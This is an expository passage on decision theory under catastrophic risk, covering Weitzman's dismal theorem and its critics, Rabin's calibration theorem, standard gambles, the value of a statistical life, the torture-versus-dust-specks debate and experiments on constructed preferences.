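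A limit on warming would not limit the harm, however. Weitzman had already argued that economists know even less about the damage from high temperatures than about the temperatures themselves. Most models multiply consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming and a is a constant, and he saw no better reason for this than habit. He preferred exp(−aT²). If both formulas give a 3% loss at 3 °C, both give about 8% at 5 °C. At 20 °C, the usual formula leaves 42% of consumption and Weitzman's leaves 26%. At 30 °C, they leave 24% and 5%, so with η = 2, marginal utility is about 26 times as high under his formula. Weitzman admitted that he could not prove his formula was better, and added that nobody could disprove it.

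### How fat and how steep?

Nordhaus accepts the mathematics but thinks the theorem needs very special conditions. Marginal utility must become infinite as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of low consumption must shrink slowly enough for this to matter. He regards the first condition as unrealistic. A society whose preferences followed a power function with η above 1 would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

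To examine the second condition, Nordhaus assumes a power law for consumption itself. This tail is much thinner than Weitzman's, in which the logarithm of consumption follows a power law. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^k, expected marginal utility is finite when η is less than k. Nordhaus instead requires η to be less than k + 1. That is correct only if k is the exponent of the probability density, but the exponents he later estimates describe the cumulative probability.

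Nordhaus estimated the exponent k from declines in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the periods. For these declines k was 4.2, but for declines of more than 70% it was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) gives a range of 1.5 to 4 for η, based on the literature. With η = 2, expected marginal utility is finite for both estimates of k, but with η = 3 it is infinite for the lower one. Nordhaus's conclusion that the tail is not fat enough to make expected marginal utility infinite is therefore less secure than he suggests.

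The evidence for the lower exponent is also thin. The periods overlap, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A country that collapses can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which would not be true of the whole world.

### The first unit and the whole bill

The theorem is about the value of one small addition to future consumption, not how much society should spend in total. Millner attributes this objection to Horowitz and Lange and to Karp, who all raised it in 2009.

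Suppose future consumption will equal today's except for a one-in-a-million chance that it will be zero. With η = 2, expected marginal utility is infinite, so people should save something. But once they have saved a fraction a of today's consumption, their future consumption can't fall below a, so marginal utility can't exceed 1/a². Without discounting, the best amount to save is only about 0.6% of consumption.

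Millner thinks this argument asks too much of climate policy, which can't guarantee a reserve for the future. Cutting emissions changes the odds, and very bad outcomes may stay possible whatever we do. Suppose the probability density of warming falls like T^(−g) at high temperatures, while consumption shrinks like T^(−γ). With η above 1, expected utility is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

Nordhaus's climate model has a γ of 2, and a simple model of climate feedbacks gives a g of 2. With these values, expected utility is minus infinity if η is 1.5 or more. If no policy can raise g, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity, so maximizing expected utility no longer helps us choose between them.

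The physics of warming partly avoids this problem, because the higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the climate takes to reach its final temperature. In a simplified model that Millner describes, warming after t years can't exceed a constant times √t, even if the sensitivity has no upper limit. But he adds that consumption must reach zero at some finite temperature, although many models imply that people would still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If warming has any chance of reaching the temperature at which consumption is zero, a power function with η of at least 1 again gives an expected utility of minus infinity.

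### Putting a limit on marginal utility

Pindyck argues that marginal utility should become very large as consumption approaches zero, but not infinite. Any finite limit makes expected marginal utility finite too, whatever the tail looks like. He then shows that, with such a limit, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one.

In his example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, and η is 2. He compares an exponential distribution for T, which has a thin tail, with a power law, and gives both about a 10% chance of at least 4.5 °C. He assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give these values of expected marginal utility:

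| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15 °C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13 | infinite |

If marginal utility stops rising at 5 °C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher value because it makes moderate warming more likely. It puts the chance of at least 2 °C of warming at 37%, compared with 23% for the power law. So we can't determine how much to spend just from knowing that a distribution is fat-tailed.

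The size of the effect depends on an extreme assumption about damage. In Pindyck's formula, 2 °C of warming destroys two thirds of consumption, so moderate warming contributes far more to the total than it would in a realistic model. The example shows that a thin tail can justify more spending, but not that this is likely for the actual climate.

Weitzman anticipated such proposals and wrote that anyone can replace infinity with a finite number by limiting the utility function or cutting off the tail, but the number will then depend on a limit that nobody knows how to set. The values in Pindyck's fat-tailed column show this dependence, since they keep rising as the limit moves to higher temperatures. The two economists disagree less about the mathematics than about whether a reasonable limit would be low enough to make the tail unimportant.

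Pindyck also points out that climate change is not the only possible catastrophe. If twelve different threats each seemed to justify spending 10% of national income, the total would be 120%, so society can't decide how much to spend on one threat without considering the others. Weitzman replies that other threats do not make climate change less serious, and that it worries him more than most of them.

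### Utility functions that stay finite

A utility function can also have finite marginal utility at zero without a sudden cut-off. Millner proposes one in which marginal utility is proportional to (ν + C/η)^(−η), where ν > 0. As ν approaches zero, the function becomes the power function again. With η = 4 and a very fat tail, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduces expected marginal utility by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the value of ν makes little difference, which Millner takes as a reason to prefer values in that range.

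With ν = 1, however, the marginal utility of someone with nothing is only 2.4 times that of someone at today's level of consumption. The tail hardly matters because, under this function, destitution is only moderately worse than ordinary life. Millner acknowledges that one still has to justify the choice of ν.

He also cites a theorem that, if utility has a limit, sufficiently improbable events can't change which of two policies is better. But how improbable they must be depends on the limit and the policies. In Weitzman's example of a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, utility has a limit for both values of λ, yet the justified spending is 33% of consumption when λ = 100 and 83% when λ = 1,000.

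Bounds on individual utility may not carry over to society. Millner imagines people who each have a bounded utility function but differ in how strongly they dislike risk. If a few of them have arbitrarily strong aversion, the sum of everyone's utilities can be minus infinity even when consumption is above zero. This result depends on how he scales the utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the zero and unit of each person's utility open, so we can't use preferences between gambles to decide which scaling is fair. If we instead gave everyone a utility of 0 at zero consumption and 1 at today's level, the sum would be finite.

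Catastrophes also change the size of the population. Millner notes that Weitzman's model in effect measures the average utility of whoever is alive, so it rates a few starving survivors as badly as billions of starving people. He prefers to subtract a fixed threshold from the average and multiply the result by the number of people alive. This reduces the weight of the worst outcomes, because few people would be left to experience them. Using this measure is an ethical choice about the value of additional lives, which the dismal theorem does not address.

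In *Economics meets statistics*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013) worked out more generally which utility functions can be combined with fat tails. For a broad class of functions, expected marginal utility is finite under every distribution if and only if marginal utility is finite at zero. They conclude that Weitzman's infinity comes from pairing a utility function with an incompatible distribution. Their argument assumes that no society would give up everything to reduce a risk. This assumption is reasonable, but it already rules out Weitzman's conclusion.

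They then tested a suitable function in a simplified version of Nordhaus's climate model with two ten-year periods. They defined a catastrophe as half the world's population living in extreme poverty. Replacing a normal distribution of economic shocks with a Student-t raised the probability of a catastrophe about 43,000-fold, from around 1 in 2 billion to around 1 in 50,000. Yet the best policy hardly changed. Under both distributions, the world should cut its emissions by 9.1% in the first period.

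Ikefuji and colleagues regard this stability as a strength, but it provides little evidence about catastrophes two centuries away. Twenty years is too short for emission cuts to prevent much warming, and the model's temperatures are almost the same under all the policies they report.

The stability also depends on the utility function that Ikefuji and colleagues use. Its relative risk aversion at today's consumption is 2, the same as in Weitzman's main example, so the two functions are similar for small gains and losses but differ as consumption approaches zero. With Ikefuji and colleagues' function, marginal utility can rise to at most 56 times its present value. In Weitzman's model, it can rise to about 10,000 times its present value if λ is 100, and to about a million times if λ is 1,000.

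## How far can a utility curve measured on ordinary stakes be extended?

Someone who knows every probability exactly still needs a utility for each outcome. For the worst outcomes, she has to extend a curve she measured on much milder gambles.

### Two curves and one coin flip

We set a person's current wealth and her marginal utility at that level both to 1. She would pay at most 1% of her wealth to avoid a fair coin flip that would raise or lower it by 10%.

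A power curve with a relative risk aversion of 2 fits this answer. Its formula is U(W) = 1 − 1/W. The average of 1/W over the two results of the flip, 1.1 and 0.9, is 1.0101, or 1/0.99, so the flip is exactly as good as keeping 99% of her wealth for certain. An exponential curve with a coefficient of 2,

U(W) = (1 − e^(−2(W − 1)))/2,

fits almost as well, since it predicts a payment of 0.993%. If she owns $100,000, the two predictions differ by about $7.

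The curves agree because the payment to avoid a small gamble is roughly half the curve's coefficient times the gamble's variance, which is 0.01 here. From her answer we can infer how sharply the curve bends near her current wealth, but very little about its shape at lower levels of wealth. The table shows how much utility she would lose on each curve. The last column is for someone who would pay 1.5% to avoid the flip, which implies a power curve with a coefficient of 3.

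| Share of wealth lost | Power curve, coefficient 2 | Exponential curve, coefficient 2 | Power curve, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 99% | 99 | 3.1 | 5,000 |

For a loss of 99%, the power curve with coefficient 2 gives a utility loss about 32 times as large as the exponential curve does. If her answer were half a percentage point higher, the power curve's utility loss would grow 50-fold, while the exponential curve's would only double, to 6.2.

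The choice of curve and coefficient changes how much a person should pay to avoid an extreme loss. Suppose she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 99% of her wealth. To remove that risk, she should pay up to 9% of her wealth if her utility follows the power curve with coefficient 2, up to 70% if the coefficient is 3, and up to 0.3% if her utility follows the exponential curve.

Asking about a larger coin flip helps a little to distinguish the two curves. To avoid a flip that would raise or lower her wealth by 50%, she would pay 25% of her wealth if her utility follows the power curve with coefficient 2, and 22% if it follows the exponential curve. But few people have faced such a gamble, and a curve that fits her answers to both flips could still take almost any shape below half of her current wealth.

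### Why smaller bets make it worse

A utility curve measured on small bets is unreliable for large stakes, even though people have more experience with small bets. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) explains why. Many people would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. Suppose someone would refuse it at every level of wealth and maximizes the expected utility of her wealth. Rabin's calibration theorem implies that she would also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin flip, however large the possible gain. The theorem assumes only that more money is better and that each further dollar is worth no more than the one before.

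The argument adds up what the money above and below her current wealth can be worth.

1. Choose the unit so that the last $100 she owns are worth 100. Because she refuses the bet, the next $110 are worth at most 100.
2. She would also refuse the bet if she were $110 richer. The $110 after that are therefore worth at most as much as the $100 just below them, which is at most 10/11 of 100, or about 91. Each further $110 is again worth at most 10/11 of the $110 before. The sum 100 + 91 + 83 + … never exceeds 1,100, however much she wins.
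3. Below her current wealth, the values rise instead. The first $110 she could lose are worth at least 110, the next $110 at least 121, and so on. Losing $1,000 costs her at least 1,500.

No prize can make up for the loss, since the loss takes away 1,500 units of utility and no prize can add more than 1,100. Rabin lists many similar cases. A person who always refuses to risk $100 for $101 would refuse to risk $10,000 for any sum. One who always refuses to risk $1,000 for $1,050 would refuse to risk $20,000 for any sum.

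Rabin's argument has extreme implications even without the assumption that a person refuses a small bet at every level of wealth. In one example, she turns down a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. Above that, Rabin assumes only that her utility curve never bends upwards. From a wealth of $340,000, she would still turn down a coin flip to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

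The theorem also applies when we fit a power curve to a small bet. A person with $100,000 is indifferent to a bet to lose $100 or gain $110 only if her coefficient is about 91. On that curve, losing 99% of her wealth would lower her utility by more than 10^177, in the units of the table above. The same person may well pay 1% of her wealth to avoid the 10% flip, which implies a coefficient of 2. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the size of the bet, and its values for a catastrophe are most absurd when it is based on the kinds of bets people know best.

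Rabin applies the same reasoning to a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson, who refused a single coin flip to lose $100 or gain $200 but would have accepted a hundred of them. The hundred flips gain $5,000 on average and have a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Samuelson had proved in 1963 that someone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse one such flip at every wealth level in a wide enough range must also refuse the hundred. He thought his colleague was wrong to accept them, but Rabin thinks the theory doesn't describe the colleague, because the utility curve it requires would make a dollar worth about 8 × 10^20 times as much to him if he were $10,000 poorer. An exponential curve that makes him indifferent to the single flip gives the same number.

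### What the refusals mean

People buy houses and start businesses, so they don't have the preferences the theorem implies. At least one of its assumptions must be false for them, and economists disagree about which.

Rabin's explanation is loss aversion. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. If losses count double and utility is otherwise a straight line on each side, a person will refuse to risk $100 to win $110 on a coin flip, but will risk $1,000 to win anything over $2,000. The refusal of the small bet then comes from the change in slope at the reference point, so it can't be used to estimate how the curve bends elsewhere.

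A kinked line can also explain the person's answer to the 10% coin flip. If losses count 1.25 times as much as gains, she will pay exactly 1% of her wealth to avoid the flip, and losing 99% of her wealth would lower her utility by about 1.2. Her answer is therefore consistent with a utility loss of 1.2, 3.1 or 99.

Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, tested this explanation on 77 students in Rotterdam. When they offered a coin flip to lose €10 or gain €11, 88% refused. They then described one choice in two ways. In one version, students would receive €11 and could then accept or decline a bet to lose €10 or gain €11. In the other, they would receive €1 and could then choose between a certain €10 and a gamble for €21 or nothing. Both versions offer a certain €11 or a gamble between €22 and €1. (The experimenters adjusted the odds for each student to offset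 any tendency to treat a 50% chance as smaller or larger than it is. The average chance of winning was 52%.)

The safe option attracted 78% of students in the version with a possible loss and 62% in the version without one. A theory in which only final wealth matters can't explain the difference. A majority still chose the safe option when no loss was possible, but in a sample of this size the 62% was not clearly different from half. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the cause mainly because they had ruled out the other explanations. The students' utility for these small sums was close to a straight line, so its curvature didn't explain their preference for the safe option.

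They also report an earlier experiment by Cox and colleagues that tested Rabin's assumption about different levels of wealth. Most of the 41 German students preferred a certain sum to a coin flip that would add €110 to it or subtract €100, at each of six sums from €3,000 to €110,000. If the students thought of these sums as changes in their wealth, their choices contradict expected utility with any plausible curve. If they took the certain sum as their reference point, loss aversion explains their choices. Lipman and Attema (2019), in *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*, applied the test to health, where economists also usually assume a curved utility function.

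Another explanation is that people consider each bet on its own and forget the other risks in their lives. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) proves that it is hard for any theory to explain why people refuse small, favorable bets without assuming this neglect. For every bet with limited stakes and a positive average gain, some level of background risk, for example from investments or illness, makes accepting the bet at least as likely as refusing it to leave a person with more than any given amount of wealth. Anyone who takes that background risk into account and prefers better chances must then accept the bet. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) models people who leave out the background risk because the bet in front of them comes to mind more easily.

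Changing how the theory treats probabilities does not remove the problem. In *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (2006), Safra and Segal derived similar absurdities for many alternatives to expected utility in which people still care about final wealth. Some versions escape their result. For example, people who give the 50% chance of winning a weight below 10/21 can refuse the €11 bet even with a straight-line utility curve. But when Bleichrodt and colleagues raised the chance of winning to 63% on average, enough to cancel this effect, 74% of students still refused.

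Other authors defend expected utility itself. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, treats Rabin's argument as evidence of problems in how economists apply the theory. The theory requires a utility for each outcome, but outcomes don't have to be levels of total wealth. This defence works, but it makes extrapolation harder. If utilities attach to gains and losses, being left with $1,000 has no single utility for a person, because the utility depends on how much she started with.

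The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *It’s as if you went into a bathroom in a bar*, accepts expected utility as a standard for good decisions and says that refusing small favourable bets makes no financial sense. He faults analysts who infer a sharply curved utility of money from these refusals, which in his view are not evidence about how bad a large loss would be. He made the argument in a 1998 article, and the philosopher Hansson made it for exponential curves in 1988.

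Reference-dependent models still have to specify how people treat large losses. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) describes a model in which the extra penalty for losses shrinks as a bet grows. With suitable numbers, a person in the model refuses a small bet of Rabin's type but accepts the same bet scaled up. This avoids the absurd refusals, but the rule for shrinking the penalty comes from the model, and seeing someone refuse a bet at one small scale can't confirm it.

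### Starting from the extremes

Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, starts instead with extreme gambles where the choice seems obvious and works out which power utility curves imply those choices.

Levy uses two gambles to argue that the coefficient of relative risk aversion must lie between 0.75 and 1.15. In the first, a person has a 1% chance of owning all the wealth in the world, about $1,000 trillion, and otherwise ends up with $1. If her coefficient is below 0.75, she prefers this gamble to a certain $10 million. In the second, she chooses between owning $1 for certain and flipping a coin that leaves her with either one cent or a very large sum. If her coefficient is above 1.15, she takes the dollar even when the large sum is all the wealth in the world. Levy thinks hardly anyone would make either choice.

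Levy's narrow range would greatly reduce the uncertainty about extreme losses. He cites published estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.14 to 3. On a power curve, the utility lost when wealth falls by 99% is between 1.1 and 5,000 for those estimates, and between 2.7 and 6.6 for his range. But someone within his range would pay only about 0.4% to 0.6% of her wealth to avoid the 10% coin flip, so his range doesn't fit a person who would pay 1%.

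The argument for the upper limit is also weaker than it looks. Someone who owns one cent is hardly worse off than someone who owns a dollar, since both are destitute, so almost everyone would take the gamble. This is good evidence that the utility curve does not keep getting steeper all the way down to one cent, but it doesn't show how sharply the curve bends for someone with a house and a salary. Levy says that his limits also hold if people need a minimum level of wealth to survive, but his test then compares one dollar above that minimum with one cent above it, so the same objection applies. He acknowledges that one could instead drop the assumption of a constant coefficient.

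There are some independent reasons to prefer the power curve to the exponential one. On an exponential curve, a rich person and a poor person would pay the same number of dollars to avoid the same bet, which is unrealistic. Levy also cites many studies in which constant relative risk aversion fits large financial decisions. Those studies observe people managing substantial wealth, so they can't show what the curve looks like for someone who has lost nearly all of it.

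### The standard gamble with tiny probabilities

A standard gamble seems to avoid extrapolation, because the respondent compares the catastrophe directly with a mild harm such as a headache. If she is indifferent between a certain headache and a probability p of the catastrophe, the catastrophe is D = 1/p times as bad as the headache.

Suppose a woman is asked what probability p of a catastrophe would be as bad as a certain headache. Her answer implies that the catastrophe is 1/p times as bad as the headache. The worse the catastrophe, the smaller p has to be, and a tenfold error in p always causes a tenfold error in the estimate of how bad the catastrophe is. If she would say 1 in 100,000 after thinking perfectly clearly, but she answers 1 in 10,000, the catastrophe seems 10,000 times as bad as a headache when it is really 100,000 times as bad for her. This tenfold error comes from an answer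 that was off by only 0.009 percentage points. On the usual scale, where the catastrophe is 0 and full health is 1, a headache would have a utility of 0.9999 or 0.99999, and most researchers would round either figure to 1.

The estimate of D also depends on how we combine different people's answers. If half of a group says 1 in 1,000 and the other half says 1 in 100,000, the average p is about 1 in 2,000, which gives a D of about 2,000. But if we calculate D for each person and then average, we get 50,500. We can't choose between the two from the answers alone, because they contain no information about how one person's utilities compare with another's.

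There is some evidence that people pay little attention to differences between tiny probabilities. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, gave 519 people between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth 10 cents per thousand, and asked them to choose between two options. The riskier option offered a larger gain but carried a small chance of losing all their points. For half of the participants, the other option had no such risk, and a slight majority chose this safe option. For the rest, the other option carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, compared with 15 in 10,000 for the riskier option, and a clear majority chose the riskier one.

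Perfors and Van Dam suggest that people noticed whether there was a risk but treated the two small risks as equal, so they chose based on the gains. Their choices also hardly varied with the number of points at stake, although the riskier option was better on average for people with fewer than 5,000 points and worse for people with more. Losing everything meant losing only 30 to 70 cents, so the experiment is weak evidence about real catastrophes. But a standard gamble for a catastrophe depends on the respondent noticing such differences between small probabilities.

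Errors of this kind need not cancel out. Perfors and Van Dam note that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they read them in a description. If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a headache for a respondent, but she treats a stated 1 in 10,000 chance of it as though it were 1 in 1,000, she will be indifferent between that chance and a certain headache. The interviewer will then record the catastrophe as 10,000 times as bad.

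An interviewer can avoid tiny probabilities by comparing outcomes in steps. The first step could compare a headache with something ten times as bad, the second could compare that outcome with something ten times worse again, and so on. Five steps cover a 100,000-fold range, and no probability needs to be smaller than 1 in 10. But errors multiply across the steps, so if each ratio is too high by a factor of 1.5, the final figure is too high by a factor of 7.6. The last steps still involve outcomes the respondent has never experienced.

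### Putting a price on small risks of death

Death is the one catastrophe for which economists have a lot of data on actual choices, because people often trade small changes in their risk of dying against money. Some take dangerous jobs for higher pay, and others pay more for a safer car. Economists also ask people about these trade-offs in surveys.

Economists usually express what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death as the value of a statistical life. If someone would pay $1,000 to reduce her chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they divide $1,000 by 1/10,000 and get $10 million. The life is called statistical because if 10,000 people each paid $1,000 for that reduction, they would pay $10 million in total and prevent one death on average, though nobody would know whose.

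Measuring this rate has the same weakness as the standard gamble, because both divide by a small probability. If a job raises the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000 more, the usual estimate is $10 million. But if the workers think the extra risk is 1 in 20,000, they are behaving as if the value were $20 million. The estimate can also be off because dangerous jobs may be unpleasant in other ways, and because they attract people who mind the danger less.

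Even a perfect measurement would apply only to small risks. Suppose a woman has $1 million, including future earnings, and cares about money only while she is alive. Her utility follows a power curve with a coefficient of 2. We set the utility of death to zero and choose the level of the curve so that her value of a statistical life is $10 million. The table compares simple multiplication with what she would do.

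| Chance of death | $10 million × the chance | Most she would pay to remove the risk | Least she would accept to take it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $999 | $1,001 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $91,000 | $112,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $500,000 | $333,000 | $1.1 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $500,000 | no sum is enough |
| Certain | $10 million | $909,000 | no sum is enough |

She can't pay $10 million to escape certain death because she doesn't have it. She also wouldn't accept certain death for $10 million, since she would not be alive to spend it. For small risks the three amounts are almost equal, so data on small risks can't be used to find where they begin to diverge. The risk at which no sum is enough, about 1 in 11 here, depends on the curve. If the curve had no upper limit, some sum would be enough for any risk short of certainty.

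Extinction is even further from ordinary stakes. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives $80 quadrillion, about 80 times Levy's figure for all the wealth in the world. Nobody could pay that amount, so it is not a price in the usual sense. The multiplication also ignores that a person who pays to avoid a car accident expects her family and her country to survive it, whereas extinction would end those too, along with every later generation. Whether and how much later generations count is a moral question that wage data can't settle, so Weitzman had to guess when he raised his life-value parameter to cover the loss of civilisation.

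### Torture and dust specks

The most extreme extrapolation in this debate comes from a thought experiment published in 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable dust speck in the eye. The number 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in a tower about 7.6 trillion threes high. The specks have no further consequences, such as car crashes.

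Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse, because a speck is slightly bad and any fixed amount of badness multiplied by 3^^^3 exceeds the badness of the torture. He does not claim to know how bad a speck is, and says he chose a number so large that nobody would need to do the arithmetic. His broader argument is about consistency. He always prefers saving more lives to fewer, but someone with limited resources who refuses to add up harms will sometimes save fewer than she could have.

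His supporters in the discussion that followed made a related argument. Most people would agree that it is worse for a thousand people to be tortured for fifty years minus a day than for one person to be tortured for the full fifty years. They would probably also agree that it is worse still for a thousand times as many people to suffer slightly less. If they accept every step down to dust specks, and their preferences are transitive, they must conclude that enough specks are worse than torture. Anyone who disagrees must reject at least one step, and so hold that no number of people suffering one harm can outweigh one person suffering a slightly greater harm.

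One forum commenter replied that his preferences come with something like error bars. He said that evolution and a few decades of experience have tuned them for situations he might meet, and that a choice involving 3^^^3 people is so far from those situations that the error bars are much larger than the values. He agreed that a perfect preference function would not have this defect, but he saw no reason to think that fixing his preferences for impossible cases would improve them for real ones.

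The commenter's error bars don't answer Yudkowsky if they cover only how bad a speck is. Someone might be unsure whether a speck is a millionth or a trillionth as bad as the torture, but 3^^^3 is so large that the specks are worse in total either way. To answer him, the commenter needs to be unsure whether harms to different people add up at all.

That doubt is reasonable, because experience can't settle it. Suppose a speck is one trillionth as bad as the torture. If harms simply add up, a million specks are one millionth as bad as the torture. A rule that makes the total level off at a tenth of the torture gives a figure for a million specks that differs by only about 1 part in 200,000. With 3^^^3 specks, simple addition gives an unimaginably large total, while the second rule gives a tenth of the torture. Yudkowsky's side can object that the second rule is unfair, since each new victim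 counts for less than the one before even though the speck feels the same. But this is a moral argument for adding, and it doesn't depend on any measurement of how bad things are.

Yudkowsky's argument is harder to dismiss when the numbers are realistic. Governments choose between preventing many minor injuries and preventing a few deaths, and if their choices are inconsistent, they could prevent more of both with the same money. But uncertainty in the estimates also matters more when the numbers are realistic. Suppose harms add up and a second of torture is as bad as 10,000 specks. Fifty years of torture are then as bad as 16 trillion specks, or about 2,000 for each of 8 billion people. If a second of torture is as bad as 10 million specks, the figure is 2 million each. The first ratio makes 100,000 specks for everyone worse than the torture, and the second makes the torture worse. A person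 could choose consistently using either ratio, so she also needs to know which is closer to the truth.

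## Do people have numerical utilities even for ordinary experiences?

When we ask which ratio is closer to the truth, we assume that the person has a true ratio. We make a similar assumption whenever we extend a curve to a catastrophe, because the curve starts from utilities for headaches, noise and other mild experiences. Many psychologists doubt that people have these utilities before someone asks for them. They describe preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering a question and are influenced by how it is asked.

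Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, thinks people's preferences often don't exist until someone asks about them. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires, which he takes from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

### Two bets in a casino

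In an experiment published in 1973, Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas pairs of bets played with 25-cent chips. In a typical pair, one bet had a high probability of winning (the P bet) and the other had a large prize (the $ bet).

| | Win | Lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 12 chips, with probability 11/12 | 24 chips, with probability 1/12 | 9 chips |
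| $ bet | 79 chips, with probability 2/12 | 5 chips, with probability 10/12 | 9 chips |

The gamblers first chose between the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose each bet about equally often, but about 88% set a higher price on the $ bet, including 87% of those who had chosen the P bet.

No single utility function fits both answers. If the P bet has more expected utility for a gambler, she should also want more money for it. Someone who stands by both answers can also lose money. Say she values the $ bet at 14 chips and the P bet at 8. An experimenter sells her the $ bet for 14 chips, swaps it for the P bet, which she prefers, and then buys the P bet back for 8. She has lost 6 chips without playing either bet. Slovic and Lichtenstein had already found that some people stick to their answers and so can keep losing money this way.

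The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this finding. They listed 13 possible flaws, including weak incentives and the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists, and designed their experiments to remove them. The reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in markets with many rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can learn to give consistent answers, but this doesn't show that they had a consistent ranking before they learned.

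Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later traced about 90% of reversals to a difference between choosing and pricing, and the other 10% to circular preferences. In nearly two thirds of cases, people priced the $ bet higher than their own choices between the bet and cash implied. People probably give dollar amounts more weight when they have to answer in dollars. In a separate study, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week of free films, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

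A person answers a standard gamble with a probability and a survey about compensation with a sum of money. These two ways of measuring utility can rank the same outcomes differently, and we can't assume that either gives the person's true ranking.

### The price of an unpleasant noise

A person might have clear utilities for simple experiences but struggle to combine them with probabilities when evaluating gambles. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested this possibility in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, using an experience that people could sample before putting a price on it.

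Their main experiment involved 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), most of them students. Each listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. The experimenters asked some of them whether, hypothetically, they would listen to it again for 10 cents, asked others the same question about 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. Psychologists call the number in a question like this an anchor, because later answers tend to stay close to it.

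All participants then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each length. After each answer, a computer drew a random price between 5 cents and $1. If this price was higher than the participant's, she heard the sound and was paid that amount. Her answer affected only whether she heard the sound, so her best strategy was to name her true minimum.

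People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and 44 cents for those without an anchor. The gap did not close over the nine trials, even as people gained experience with the sound. Yet everyone asked for more when the sound was longer. The average price was 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute, and the ratios between these prices were about the same in all three groups.

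Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. A person's answers scale sensibly with one another, but their overall level depends on something irrelevant. They found it in several other settings:

| What people valued | Participants | After a low anchor | After a high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds of 10 to 60 seconds | 132 | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Sounds of 100 to 600 seconds | 90 | $3.55 | $5.76 |
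| A 60-second sound, in an auction | 53 | 67 cents | $2.11 |
| A sour drink, in seconds of noise | 59 | 82 | 162 |

In the experiment with longer sounds, the anchor came from the first three digits of each student's social security number. A student with the digits 678 had to consider whether she would listen to the sound if paid $6.78. She was unlikely to think that this number contained information about the sound. Students then bid in auctions in groups of six to eight, and the three lowest bidders heard the sound and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within each group moved closer together over time, but the bids of groups with different anchors did not converge.

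The experiment with the sour drink, a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, did not involve money. People first considered whether they would rather have a medium-sized drink or listen to the sound for either one minute or three. They then chose between various amounts of each. Those who had considered three minutes were willing to listen to roughly twice as much noise to avoid the drink. The anchor therefore changed the exchange rate between two unpleasant experiences that people had just sampled.

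The anchor had no clear effect on some comparisons between the sound and other unpleasant experiences. After the experiment with longer sounds, students ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds, having a blood test or dropping an ice cream. Students with high and low anchors gave it similar ranks. In another experiment, with 44 students, the anchor did not clearly affect whether they preferred the sound or having a finger squeezed in a vise.

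To explain the pattern, Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If someone offers her the ordinary bottle for $25, her range doesn't determine whether she accepts, and anything might influence her decision. If she accepts, she then has to value the rare bottle at more than $25 to stay consistent.

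The experiment with 44 students supports this account. They priced three different but similarly unpleasant sounds, each after a different anchor. The anchors were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. By the last sound, everyone had seen all three anchors, but students who had started with 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 for those who had started with 10. If they had treated the anchors as information, the order shouldn't have mattered.

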